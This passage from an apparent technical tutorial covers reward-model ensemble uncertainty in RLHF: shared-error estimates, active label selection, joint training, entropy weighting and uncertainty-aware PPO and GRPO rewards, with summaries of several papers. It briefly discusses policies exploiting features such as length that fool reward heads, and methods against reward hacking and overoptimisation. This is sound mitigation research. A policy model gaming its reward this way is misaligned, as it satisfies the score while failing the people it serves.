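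Neither check measures shared errors that have nothing to do with length. For that, Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the scores with two independent measures of quality. In an attribute test, these can be two annotators who each rate both responses in a pair. For pair $i$, let $\Delta_i^{(1)}$ be the ensemble's mean gap minus the first annotator's gap, and $\Delta_i^{(2)}$ the same for the second annotator. With $n$ pairs, the error variance of the ensemble mean is about

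$$\hat v = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i^{(1)}\Delta_i^{(2)} .$$

With only one annotator, random variation in the ratings would look like an error shared by every ensemble member. Multiplying the ensemble's differences from two annotators removes this variation on average, provided that the annotators' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. Suppose the estimated error variance $\hat v$ is 0.20 and residual disagreement among five members is 0.12. Disagreement contributes 0.12/5 = 0.024 to the error variance, so the remaining 0.176, or 88%, is shared.

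The developer should first put the scores on the same scale as the ratings, because a head that spreads its scores too narrowly will seem to make errors even when its ranking is perfect. The estimate also needs many pairs. Afrin and Shihab calculated that, in their mathematics test, a guaranteed upper limit on the error variance would need about 100,000 pairs to be informative, so a bootstrap interval is more practical. If both annotators favour long responses, the method won't detect that bias. Two AI judges are a risky substitute for people. On open-ended prompts, the scores of two judges from different model families had a correlation of −0.21, so they can't both have been good measures of quality.

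### Checks with controlled edits

A developer can test for a suspected bias by editing responses, without collecting many new ratings. To test a coherence head for length bias, the developer adds accurate but unnecessary sentences to a response and asks a few people to confirm that it has not become more coherent. Suppose the five members' coherence scores then rise by 0.31, 0.28, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.26. The average rise is 0.30 and the standard deviation is only 0.03, so disagreement is low even though every member wrongly scores the edited response as more coherent. Afrin and Shihab point to related stress tests by Akter and colleagues, which separate real improvements in content from changes in features that a policy could exploit.

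The developer should also make edits that ought to change the score. Shuffling the sentences of an explanation should lower its coherence score, and changing one number in a correct solution should lower its correctness score but barely affect coherence. If no member's score drops when it should, the members share an error that their disagreement won't reveal. If a language model makes the edits, the double rewriting described earlier can cancel some of the unintended changes it introduces.

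Edits only test for biases that the developer has thought of. To find others, the developer can follow Eisenstein and colleagues and track simple features of the policy's responses, such as length, lists, copied text and numbers. If a feature becomes much more common than in the labelled data, people should rate some of the responses that contain it, including those on which the members agree. They should also rate a random sample of all responses, because rating only the disputed ones would miss errors that every member makes.

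## Reducing the uncertainty through data and reward-model training

The best way to reduce an attribute's uncertainty depends on its cause. More labels won't help much if annotators read the instructions differently, and clearer instructions won't help if nearly every response in the training data is equally coherent. The earlier tests point to these remedies:

| What the tests found | Remedy |
|---|---|
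| Disagreement falls as the number of labels grows | More labels, mainly where members disagree |
| New annotators don't reproduce the original ratings | Clearer rating instructions |
| Training responses hardly differ on the attribute | Responses that differ more |
| The backbone represents the attribute poorly, but comparisons are plentiful | Joint training on ratings and comparisons |
| Two heads can't tell their attributes apart | One merged attribute |
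| The attribute stays unstable after all this | Less weight in the composite |

By the earlier formula for linear heads, annotation instructions that halve the variance of the label noise reduce uncertainty as much as doubling the number of labels. The developer should test new instructions on a few hundred responses with two separate groups of annotators. If agreement between the groups improves, annotators should also re-rate the old responses so that all the training data follows the same rubric.

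Making the responses more varied can reduce uncertainty more than adding labels. Suppose one feature of the backbone measures coherence and the head must learn its weight. With $n$ responses, label noise $\sigma^2$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$ in the feature, the sampling variance of the learned weight is $\sigma^2/(n\tau^2)$. Doubling the spread of coherence therefore reduces the variance as much as collecting four times as many labels. Weaker language models are a natural source of incoherent text. Shuffling sentences is riskier because the head may learn to detect little besides the shuffling.

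To merge two attributes, the developer averages their ratings and trains one head on the average. If each attribute has an uncertainty share of 50%, and the correlation is 0.95 between their common scores and 0.3 between their residuals, the earlier formula for composites gives the merged score an uncertainty share of 40%. The merged head can't show that a response is helpful but contains a mistake, so merging only makes sense if the separate heads couldn't show this either.

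### Selecting responses to label

When labels are scarce, the developer can spend the budget on the pairs of responses that the members disagree about most:

1. Collect several responses to each prompt, preferably from different language models, and have every member score them on every attribute.
2. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, calculate the variance across members of the score gap on each attribute.
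3. Choose the pairs with the highest variance, but take only one or two per prompt so that the batch covers many topics.
4. Add some randomly chosen pairs, perhaps a fifth of the batch, to catch errors that all members share.
5. Have people rate the responses, retrain the ensemble on all the labels and repeat.

High disagreement is not enough to make a label useful, because annotators may disagree as well. If a score has variance $v$ across members and a new rating of the response has noise $\sigma^2$, the variance after training on the rating is ideally

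$$\frac{v\,\sigma^2}{v+\sigma^2}.$$

If the residual variance is 0.12 and the noise in one annotator's mark is 0.39, as estimated earlier, one mark reduces the variance only to 0.092. Averaging three marks lowers the noise to 0.13 and the variance to 0.062. Each further mark on the same response helps less, so three marks on one response remove 0.058 of variance, while one mark on each of three equally uncertain responses removes about 0.085 in total. For training, the developer should therefore usually spread the marks over more responses.

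Selection by disagreement needs a comparison with random selection, since Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from it.

### When attributes disagree about which pairs are uncertain

A pair can have a stable correctness gap but an unstable coherence gap. This is more likely when ensemble members have their own adapters than when they are linear heads on a frozen backbone.

In this constructed example, the average gap variance over all candidate pairs is 0.10 for correctness and 0.20 for coherence. The composite column uses the HelpSteer2 weights of 0.8 and 0.45 and assumes the two attributes' errors are independent. The last column is the sum of the two variances, each divided by its attribute's average.

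| | Correctness variance | Coherence variance | Composite variance | Sum of relative variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | **0.202** | 3.25 |
| Pair 2 | 0.05 | **0.40** | 0.113 | 2.50 |
| Pair 3 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.191 | **3.45** |

A developer who only wants a more stable composite should label pair 1, and one who needs a better coherence head should label pair 2. Pair 3 is the best choice if several attributes need work and annotators rate all of them each time they read a response. Annotators will often work this way, because reading takes most of their time. Adding the raw variances would be a mistake, because the attribute with the widest score scale would dominate the selection.

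An attribute that has failed the test of whether disagreement predicts error shouldn't influence the choice. For that attribute, random pairs are safer.

### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues tested many selection rules in one system, ActiveUltraFeedback. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models write a response, and an ensemble of small heads on a frozen backbone predicts a mean reward and a standard deviation for each response. A selection rule picks two responses, and a judge model rates both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The response with the higher average becomes the preferred one. Before the next batch, the ensemble trains on all the pairs collected so far.

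Two of the rules are new, and both aim to select pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that the uncertainty bounds allow. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible score for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset from about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then used each dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on the average of four policy benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

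| Selection rule | Responses rated per prompt | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair gave a worse policy than choosing at random. It gave a slightly better reward model, but the difference of 0.019 is within the 0.02 that the researchers treat as noise. The policy may be worse because the rule measures uncertainty by the width of the range of preference probabilities. Suppose the bounds put a score gap within 1 point of its mean. If the mean gap is 0, the probability ranges from 27% to 73%, but if it is 3, the range is only 88% to 98%. So when the scores are equally uncertain, the rule picks the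 pair whose scores are closer. DeltaUCB uses only the upper bound, so it picks the pair with the gap of 3.

Choosing responses that differ widely does not always produce a good reward model. Pairing responses from a large Qwen model with responses from a small one needs no labels and produced the best policy, but it gave by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, since every pair comes from the same two models. A developer who wants a wider range of coherence would therefore do better to draw responses from many sources.

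Active selection greatly reduced the number of labels needed to train policies, but reduced it less for reward models. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the complete dataset without active selection. Policies trained on random pairs did much better with two other training methods than with DPO, but only when the number of pairs was large. Active selection reduces only the annotation work, since the system still has to generate 30 responses per prompt.

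These gains were measured on a separately trained reward model, so they don't show that the ensemble's disagreement fell. The ensemble also produces only one score. Training four heads on the judge's four ratings could let DeltaUCB select pairs for whichever attribute needs more data.

### Relabelling the policy's own responses

Another approach selects from the responses that a policy writes during training, which often differ from the reward model's training data. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, trained three LoRA reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then trained a policy with PPO on their average score. They saved the policy's responses and applied a method called UGDA:

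1. Keep the half of the responses on which the three scores have the highest variance.
2. Of these, keep the half with the most influence. A response has high influence if a training step on it would change the model in a direction that also improves its performance on validation examples.
3. Have GPT-4 rate this remaining quarter from 1 to 5, judging correctness, helpfulness and harmfulness together.
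4. Convert each rating to each member's own scale. A rating of 4, for example, becomes the 80th percentile of that member's scores.
5. Fine-tune the members on these targets by least squares and train a new policy with their average score.

The closest baseline retrained the adapters with the same label budget, a quarter of the responses, but chose them at random. A larger reward model based on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored the resulting policies:

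| Reward models | Test prompts | Random quarter | UGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Helpful | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2B | Harmless | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 7B | Helpful | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 7B | Harmless | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The Gemma 2B reward models themselves improved less. Their accuracy on held-out comparisons was 69.3% for helpfulness and 68.5% for harmlessness, compared with 66.8% and 66.1% for the best baselines. Selecting examples by variance alone or influence alone produced worse policies than using both, so disagreement explains only part of the gains. On RewardBench, UGDA improved every category except reasoning, perhaps because few reasoning examples were selected.

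Sun and colleagues also report a lower "reward variance" for their policies, but this measures the spread of the larger model's scores across responses, not whether the three members agree.

A version for attribute scores would need GPT-4 to rate each attribute separately, because using one overall rating to correct a coherence head would also change what the head measures. The variance should also exclude offsets between ensemble members, which made up most of the raw-score variance in Banerjee and colleagues' ensemble.

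### Training on comparisons and ratings together

Ratings for separate attributes are scarce, while comparisons are plentiful. Zhang and colleagues, who argued that a model finds several scores harder to cheat than one, put both kinds of head on one backbone. Their model, SMORM, minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w^\top (f_\theta(x,y^+)-f_\theta(x,y^-))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{M}\big\|W^\top f_\theta(x,y)-\mathbf{a}\big\|_2^2 .$$

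The first term trains a preference head $w$ on comparisons $S$, and the second trains attribute heads $W$ on ratings $M$. The two datasets can contain different prompts and responses. Both terms also train the backbone $f_\theta$. Training on ratings pushes the backbone to represent several kinds of quality, which helps the preference head on unfamiliar responses. Training on comparisons helps it separate good responses from bad ones, which improves attribute heads that have few ratings.

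Zhang and colleagues support this with an argument about estimation variance. Fisher information measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. Training on a related task as well adds information $\Delta$, so $I_{\text{joint}} = I_{\text{single}} + \Delta$. If a score has gradient $g$ with respect to the parameters, its variance over different training samples is approximately $g^\top I^{-1} g$. For a model with only one parameter and a gradient of 1, if ratings provided 4 units of information and comparisons added 6, the variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.10.

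A bootstrapped ensemble estimates this variance, so by this argument, its members should disagree less after joint training. But the argument depends on having plenty of data, training that converges, and tasks that depend on the same underlying parameters. Conflicting tasks can instead interfere with each other, as Tanwar and Atanasova found with helpfulness and harmlessness.

The reported gains on RewardBench are large, especially for the attribute heads. In this table, the attribute-head score uses the average of all the heads, and the ensemble consists of three single-score models.

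| Base model and number of comparisons | Attribute heads alone | Attribute heads, joint | Preference head alone | Ensemble | Preference head, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 50.6 | 63.6 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 |

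The smaller comparison sets were paired with HelpSteer2 ratings and the larger ones with UltraFeedback ratings. Training on comparisons and ratings together can help even without new labels. When Zhang and colleagues derived comparisons from the HelpSteer2 ratings and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on both, the attribute heads' accuracy rose from 51.3% to 56.8%.

The paper's main experiments used the three-model ensemble only as a baseline for accuracy and did not measure ensemble disagreement. The results for attribute heads also don't show whether any particular attribute improved. Joint training could even make a coherence head look more reliable than it is. If training on comparisons makes every head predict something closer to overall preference, ensemble members will agree more on the coherence score even though it measures coherence less well. To check for this, the developer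 can remove the part of the coherence score that helpfulness predicts, as described earlier, and compare the share that remains before and after joint training.

### Giving unreliable attributes less weight

If an attribute stays unstable, the developer can reduce its weight. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set the weights from the entropy of each attribute's ratings. Entropy is $H = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the fraction of responses that receive rating $z$. It is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. The weight of attribute $k$ is

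$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 2$ by default. Two attributes with entropies of 0.5 and 1.5 would get weights of 0.62 and 0.38.

The idea came from a test of ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. Llama3-70B-Instruct rated the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs on each rule, and Li and colleagues checked how often the response people preferred got the higher rating. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation was −0.84 on Anthropic's data, −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF (another safety dataset) and −0.93 on the two combined. Each of these correlations rests on only ten rules, but the correlation was still −0.89 in a test with 20 rules and a smaller rating model.

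ENCORE's weights reached 88.5% accuracy on RewardBench's safety prompts, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a learned gating network. On another backbone, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%.

Rating entropy is not ensemble disagreement. Entropy describes how one set of ratings varies across responses, while disagreement describes how the members' scores for the same responses differ. The two can point in opposite directions, as in this constructed case:

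| | Correctness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's ratings | Equal numbers of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 4 for 95% of responses, 3 for 5% |
| Agreement among members | Identical ratings | Each member gives its 3s to responses at random |
| Rating entropy | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty share | 0% | 100% |
| ENCORE weight | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Correctness is perfectly stable and separates the responses well, but it gets half as much weight as coherence, which is pure noise. The small spread of the coherence ratings limits the harm, but the weighting still shifts toward the noisy attribute. HelpSteer2 may have a milder version of this problem, because most of its coherence ratings are close to the maximum and annotators agree less about coherence than about helpfulness.

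*Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, considers constant ratings unlikely and suggests that they could reflect a confident judgement that every response meets the standard. That may be true, but an attribute on which all responses are equal can't help to choose between them. The theoretical argument shows that Bradley–Terry training gives almost no weight to a rule that rates preferred and rejected responses alike on average. This includes a rule with constant ratings, which has zero entropy, so the argument doesn't settle the matter either.

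A developer with an ensemble can use the uncertainty share instead. The best estimate of the common gap is $(1-U)$ times one member's gap, so the developer can reasonably multiply each weight by $1-U_a$. In the worked tables, this lowers the coherence weight from 0.45 to 0.17 and the composite's uncertainty share from 5% to 2%. A coherence weight of zero would lower the share to 0.8%, but the composite would then ignore coherence. The final choice of weights should therefore depend on how well the composite predicts held-out human preferences.

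### False reductions

The uncertainty share can also fall without the scores improving. The table below starts from the variances in the worked coherence table and shows the effect of different changes. The accuracy column shows how often the mean of five members orders a random pair correctly, assuming normally distributed scores and no errors other than those listed.

| Change | Residual disagreement | Response variance | Uncertainty share | Accuracy |
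|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.073 | 62% | 83% |
| Better labels halve the members' error variance | 0.06 | 0.073 | 45% | 88% |
| Half of the members' error variance becomes shared | 0.06 | 0.133 | 31% | 75% |
| All scores shrink by half | 0.03 | 0.018 | 62% | 83% |
| New test responses differ more in coherence | 0.12 | 1.0 | 11% | 95% |

Making the members more alike reduces the share more than better labels do, but it lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points, so comparing ensembles by the share alone would favour the worse one. Members can become more alike if the developer stops bootstrapping the data, starts them all from the same adapter, or fine-tunes them for a long time on the same new labels.

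Developers who track only the standard deviation across members can mistake a smaller score scale for lower uncertainty. Stronger regularisation, for example, can pull all scores towards the average. If it halves each score's distance from the average, residual disagreement and response variance both fall to a quarter, and the members rank the responses exactly as before.

More varied test responses improve both the share and the accuracy, so you can detect this problem only by scoring the same responses before and after, not by checking accuracy.

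Active selection can also make progress look greater than it is. Some pairs have high measured disagreement partly by chance, so their disagreement will tend to fall in the next measurement even if nothing has improved. Suppose every pair has the same true variance and five ensemble members are used to estimate it. The 10% of pairs with the highest estimates will appear to have about 2.5 times the true variance. A fresh ensemble trained on the same data would give the true value on average, so the variance would appear to fall by 60%. The developer therefore needs to measure progress on pairs that the selection rule didn't choose.

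### A before-and-after test

The following procedure detects these false reductions:

1. Before collecting new labels, set aside a random sample of a few hundred prompts with their responses, and have several people rate the responses on each attribute. Include some responses from a trained policy. Never use this test set for training or selection.
2. Score it with the original ensemble. For each attribute, record residual disagreement, response variance, the uncertainty share and accuracy against the human ratings.
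3. Apply one remedy and train a new ensemble from scratch, with the same number of members, bootstrap scheme, starting model and regularisation. If the remedy changes one of these, as joint training may, keep the others fixed.
4. If the remedy was active selection, train another ensemble with the same number of randomly chosen new labels. This shows how much of the improvement came from the selection and how much from having more data.
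5. Score the same test responses with each new ensemble and record the same four quantities. Calculate the share of the coherence score that remains after removing helpfulness, too, if the remedy might have made the heads more alike.
6. Resample the test prompts to get a confidence interval for each change, using the same draws for all ensembles. If the budget allows, train each ensemble twice, because the interval doesn't cover differences between sets of members.

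The remedy has worked if the share falls and accuracy rises on the same responses. If the share falls but accuracy doesn't rise, the developer should check the error rate on the pairs on which members agree most. If that rate has risen, the members now share more of their mistakes, and the developer should go back to the original ensemble.

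## Using the uncertainty while training the policy

Even the best data work will leave some disagreement among ensemble members, but a developer can allow for it while training the policy. The developer can adjust the choice of training pairs, the reward, the limit on how far the policy may move, or the weight of each response in an update.

### The options

Let $\bar r$ be the members' mean score for a response and $u$ the standard deviation of their scores. For a pair of responses, $\bar g$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the gap across members, as before.

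- Before DPO, the developer can drop uncertain pairs and keep only those with $|\bar g| > k\sqrt{v}$.
- In the reward, a penalty replaces $\bar r$ with $\bar r - \lambda u$.
- A worst-case reward is the lowest member's score, $\min_m r_m$.
- A variance-weighted limit on policy change, such as $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[u^2 \log(\pi/\pi_0)\big] \le \varepsilon$, lets the policy $\pi$ move less from its starting point $\pi_0$ on responses with uncertain scores.
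- In GRPO, the developer can multiply each response's advantage (its standardised reward) by a weight that falls as $u$ rises.

The pair filter should compare the gap with the disagreement. In the worked coherence table, the gaps between responses D and A average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the gaps between D and C average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6. With $k=1$, the filter keeps the first pair and drops the second. A filter based only on disagreement could drop a pair with a gap of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, yet keep one with a gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Lou and colleagues found that keeping the more certain half of the pairs helped DPO, which suggests that even a simple filter can be worthwhile.

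The two reward adjustments are the oldest of these ideas. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tested using the lowest score as the reward and subtracting a penalty of $\lambda u^2$. Zhai and colleagues also penalised disagreement, using the diverse LoRA ensembles described earlier. A penalty on $u^2$ needs a new $\lambda$ whenever the reward scale changes, because doubling all the scores quadruples the variance. Using the lowest score becomes more conservative as the ensemble grows. For normally distributed scores, the lowest is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three members, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

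The following made-up group of responses shows how the rules differ. The last four rows give each response's reward relative to the group's average. For division by variance, the average is weighted by $1/u^2$, and the results are rescaled so that response 1 stays at 0.25.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
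| No adjustment | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Subtract one standard deviation | +0.65 | +0.15 | +0.35 | −1.15 |
| Drop if standard deviation exceeds 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Divide by variance | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.03 | −0.03 |

Dropping and dividing reduce the influence of both uncertain responses. The penalty lowers the score of response 3 but pushes that of response 4 even further down, so the policy learns most strongly from one of the least reliable scores. The penalty also makes response 2 look better than average.

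### When the adjustment does nothing

Member offsets can stop these rules from working. In the worked helpfulness table, member 1 gives the lowest score to every response, so the worst-case reward is always member 1's score and the other two members have no effect. The developer can remove the offsets by first subtracting each member's average score for the prompt. GRPO already samples a group of responses from which to compute this average. PPO often draws only one response per prompt, so the developer would need to score a few reference responses as well.

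The rules also fail on the coherence table, even though it has no offsets. The three members' scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 for every response, and the lowest score is always 0.3 below the mean. A penalty or a worst-case reward therefore subtracts the same amount from all four responses, and dividing by the variance only rescales the differences. None of these adjustments changes the ranking, even though the uncertainty share is 62%. They help only when some responses are more uncertain than others. If an attribute is equally unreliable for every response, the developer should reduce its weight instead.

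### Penalising attributes or the composite

With attribute weights $w_a$, standard deviations $u_a$ and error covariance matrix $C$, the two possible penalties are

$$\lambda\sum_a w_a u_a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\sqrt{w^\top C w}.$$

The first penalises each attribute separately and the second penalises the composite. For non-negative weights, the first is never smaller, and they are equal only if the attributes' errors are perfectly correlated. They can also rank responses differently, as in this constructed case with two equally weighted attributes:

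| | Correctness scores | Helpfulness scores | Composite scores | Composite minus attribute penalties | Composite minus composite penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3.0, 3.3, 2.7 | 3.0, 2.7, 3.3 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Response B | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 | 6.0, 6.4, 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

All three members give response A a composite score of 6.0 and disagree only about how to divide it among the attributes. Penalising disagreement on each attribute separately puts A below B, even though the members agree on A's total but not on B's. Taking the lowest score on each attribute has the same fault, giving A a total of 5.4 when every member gave it 6.0.

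A composite penalty therefore suits a policy trained on the composite. The developer doesn't need to estimate $C$ directly, since the standard deviation of the members' composite scores already includes the covariances. Separate penalties make sense when each attribute has its own role, for example when safety must reach a minimum score regardless of how high the helpfulness score is.

RVPO, a method for training on several rewards at once, penalises variance across a response's different rewards rather than across ensemble members. If every member gives a response 4 for correctness and 1 for coherence, RVPO penalises the imbalance even though the members all agree. It applies no penalty when each attribute averages 3, even if the members disagree widely. This can be a sensible way to discourage lopsided responses, but it doesn't measure whether retraining the reward model would change the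 scores.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Banerjee and colleagues define risk as the probability that training does not increase the policy's true reward. Let $d$ be the change in the probabilities of all responses and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the reward errors. The error in the estimated improvement then has variance $d^\top\Sigma d$. They prove that, for small changes, limiting this variance gives the lowest risk of any limit of the form $d^\top H d$. The result assumes that the errors are normally distributed and average zero across reward models.

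Their first version, in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiplies PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting policy by each response's reward variance. The paper gives the resulting optimal policy as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta u^2(x,y)}\right).$$

As written, the formula depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. With $\beta=1$, a response with reward −1 and variance 0.5 has an exponent of −2, while one with reward −2 and variance 4 has an exponent of −0.5, so the formula favors the worse and less certain response. Requiring the probabilities for each prompt to sum to one adds a baseline $\mu_x$, which changes the numerator to $R(x,y)-\mu_x$. The missing baseline doesn't affect the experiments, because they did not use the formula directly.

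The researchers trained 80 policies with each method in those experiments. For GPT-2 with the ten-head ensemble, the risk fell from 29% with ordinary PPO to 5%, and the average true reward did not differ significantly. In six other comparisons, which used language models as judges, the risk fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. However, the judge gave an interval, training used a random score from it, and evaluation treated the midpoint as the true score. The errors therefore averaged zero by design, so these tests could not detect an error that all judges share.

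The later method, risk-aware policy optimisation (RAPO), changes the reward and keeps PPO's usual penalty. It replaces each reward with

$$S(x,y) = \frac{R(x,y)-c_x}{u^2(x,y)}, \qquad c_x = \frac{\sum_y R(x,y)/u^2(x,y)}{\sum_y 1/u^2(x,y)} .$$

This is the rule in the last row of the constructed group above. In simulations with known rewards, a covariance-weighted limit reduced the risk from 16–19% to 5–7%. The advantage disappeared when all rewards had the same variance and grew as the variances became more unequal. Estimating the variances from too few members increased the risk. In one setting, the risk was 3.4% without variance information, 5.2% with variances estimated from three members, 2.3% with five and 1.0% with twenty.

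Banerjee and colleagues also tried RAPO on real responses, using 16 candidates for each of 512 prompts. The lowest achievable risk was about 23.5%. The ordinary PPO objective gave a risk of 29% to 32%, depending on how unequal the starting probabilities were, and RAPO gave 23.5% to 27%.

Full PPO training produced larger differences, at least for the bigger of two models. The table shows the risk for policies within a given KL distance of their starting point:

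| Policy | Method | KL 0.5 | KL 2 | KL 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary PPO | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Variance penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | RAPO | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary PPO | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Variance penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RAPO | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

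The penalty made almost no difference, perhaps because $\lambda=0.1$ was too small for this reward scale. RAPO's results for Qwen are impressive, but there are reasons for caution. Each run used only one of the ensemble's 20 heads as the reward, and the heads averaged just 58.6% accuracy on held-out comparisons. A developer with an ensemble would normally train on its mean, but the baselines did not include this. The number of Qwen runs behind each figure is about 20 according to the paper's text, but 60 to 69 according to its table of sample counts. With 20 runs, the standard error of a risk near 50% is about 11 percentage points.

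Banerjee and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with smaller ensembles, and RAPO still had the lowest risk with five members, at 14% to 22%. However, the risk of ordinary PPO at the tightest limit also rose, from 28% with 20 members to 48% with five. Ordinary PPO doesn't use the variance, so something besides the quality of the variance estimate must have changed.

The theorem doesn't cover this training either. It applies only while every response keeps a positive probability, and for a language model's long responses, keeping them all positive would require policy changes too small to be useful. RAPO also treats the errors for different responses as independent. A full covariance matrix would record that an ensemble member's offset shifts all its scores for a prompt together, so the offset would cancel. Assuming independence counts the offset as uncertainty about every response, which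 makes the responses' variances look more equal than they are. Removing the offsets before computing variances should help, and this is easier with GRPO than with PPO because GRPO samples several responses to each prompt.

### Reweighting GRPO advantages

Pan and colleagues' reward model predicts a range for each score, and they use the width of that range to weight GRPO's advantages. In their example, a prompt asks for a brief tip and the policy gives four responses. A concise, useful response scores 8, and a long, repetitive one scores 20, raising the average to 9. Ordinary GRPO therefore gives the useful response an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one +1.66.

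Their method estimates how much of the group's variance $\sigma^2$ is real. If $n_i$ is the noise variance of response $i$'s score and $\bar n$ is its average over the group, the signal variance is $q = \max(0,\,\sigma^2-\bar n)$, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. For a response with reward $r_i$ in a group with average $\mu$, the new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sqrt{q}}{q+n_i}\,(r_i-\mu).$$

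Suppose the repetitive response has a noise variance of 100 and the others have almost none. The group's variance is about 44 and the average noise variance is 25, leaving a signal variance of 19. The repetitive response's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, but the useful response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.23. The unreliable score still raises the group average $\mu$, so the policy learns to avoid the useful response. Replacing $\mu$ with a weighted average, like RAPO's $c_x$, would fix this.

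If every response in a group is equally noisy, the formula multiplies all the ordinary advantages by $\sqrt{1-U}$, where $U$ is the noise share. When $U$ is 80%, the advantages shrink to about 45% of their usual size. This is useful when a whole group of scores is unreliable, because dividing each reward by its variance and then standardising would change nothing in that case.

For a 90% interval, the paper sets the noise standard deviation to the interval's width divided by 1.645. The full width of a 90% interval for a normal distribution is $2\times1.645$ standard deviations, so this makes the noise variance four times too large. Predicted intervals also include disagreement among annotators, so the method would give less weight to responses they disagree about, even if retraining would leave the scores of those responses unchanged. A developer with an ensemble can instead use the variance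 across members after removing offsets. If the reward is the mean of $M$ members, the noise variance is this variance divided by $M$.

Pan and colleagues tested only the reward model. The mean squared error for helpfulness was 0.387 on the half of HelpSteer's test responses with the narrowest intervals, compared with 0.433 on an ensemble's most certain half and 0.611 on a random half. They report better alignment and less reward hacking in the abstract, but the paper contains no policy-training results, and its limitations section leaves such tests to future work.

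### Dropping responses on which judges disagree

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested a simpler rule in actual GRPO training. In their method, RaRE, two language-model judges each rate a response from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. The disagreement is the difference between the ratings divided by 4. If it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, RaRE replaces the response's reward with the average of the remaining responses in the group, which gives the response an advantage of zero. With $\tau=0.30$, this happens when the ratings differ by more than 1.2 points.

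RaRE can also weight each judge by its confidence. It uses the probabilities that a judge assigns to the five ratings to calculate the mean rating $E_j$ and the variance $V_j$, and gives the judge a weight of $1/(1+V_j)$. If one judge assigns all its probability to a 4 and the other averages 3 with a variance of 1, their weights are 1 and 0.5, and the combined rating is 3.67.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical prompts, with eight responses per prompt, and tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations:

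| Judges | Better judge alone | Both judges | Both, with dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, plain average | 0.338 | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.339 | 0.330 | 0.364 |

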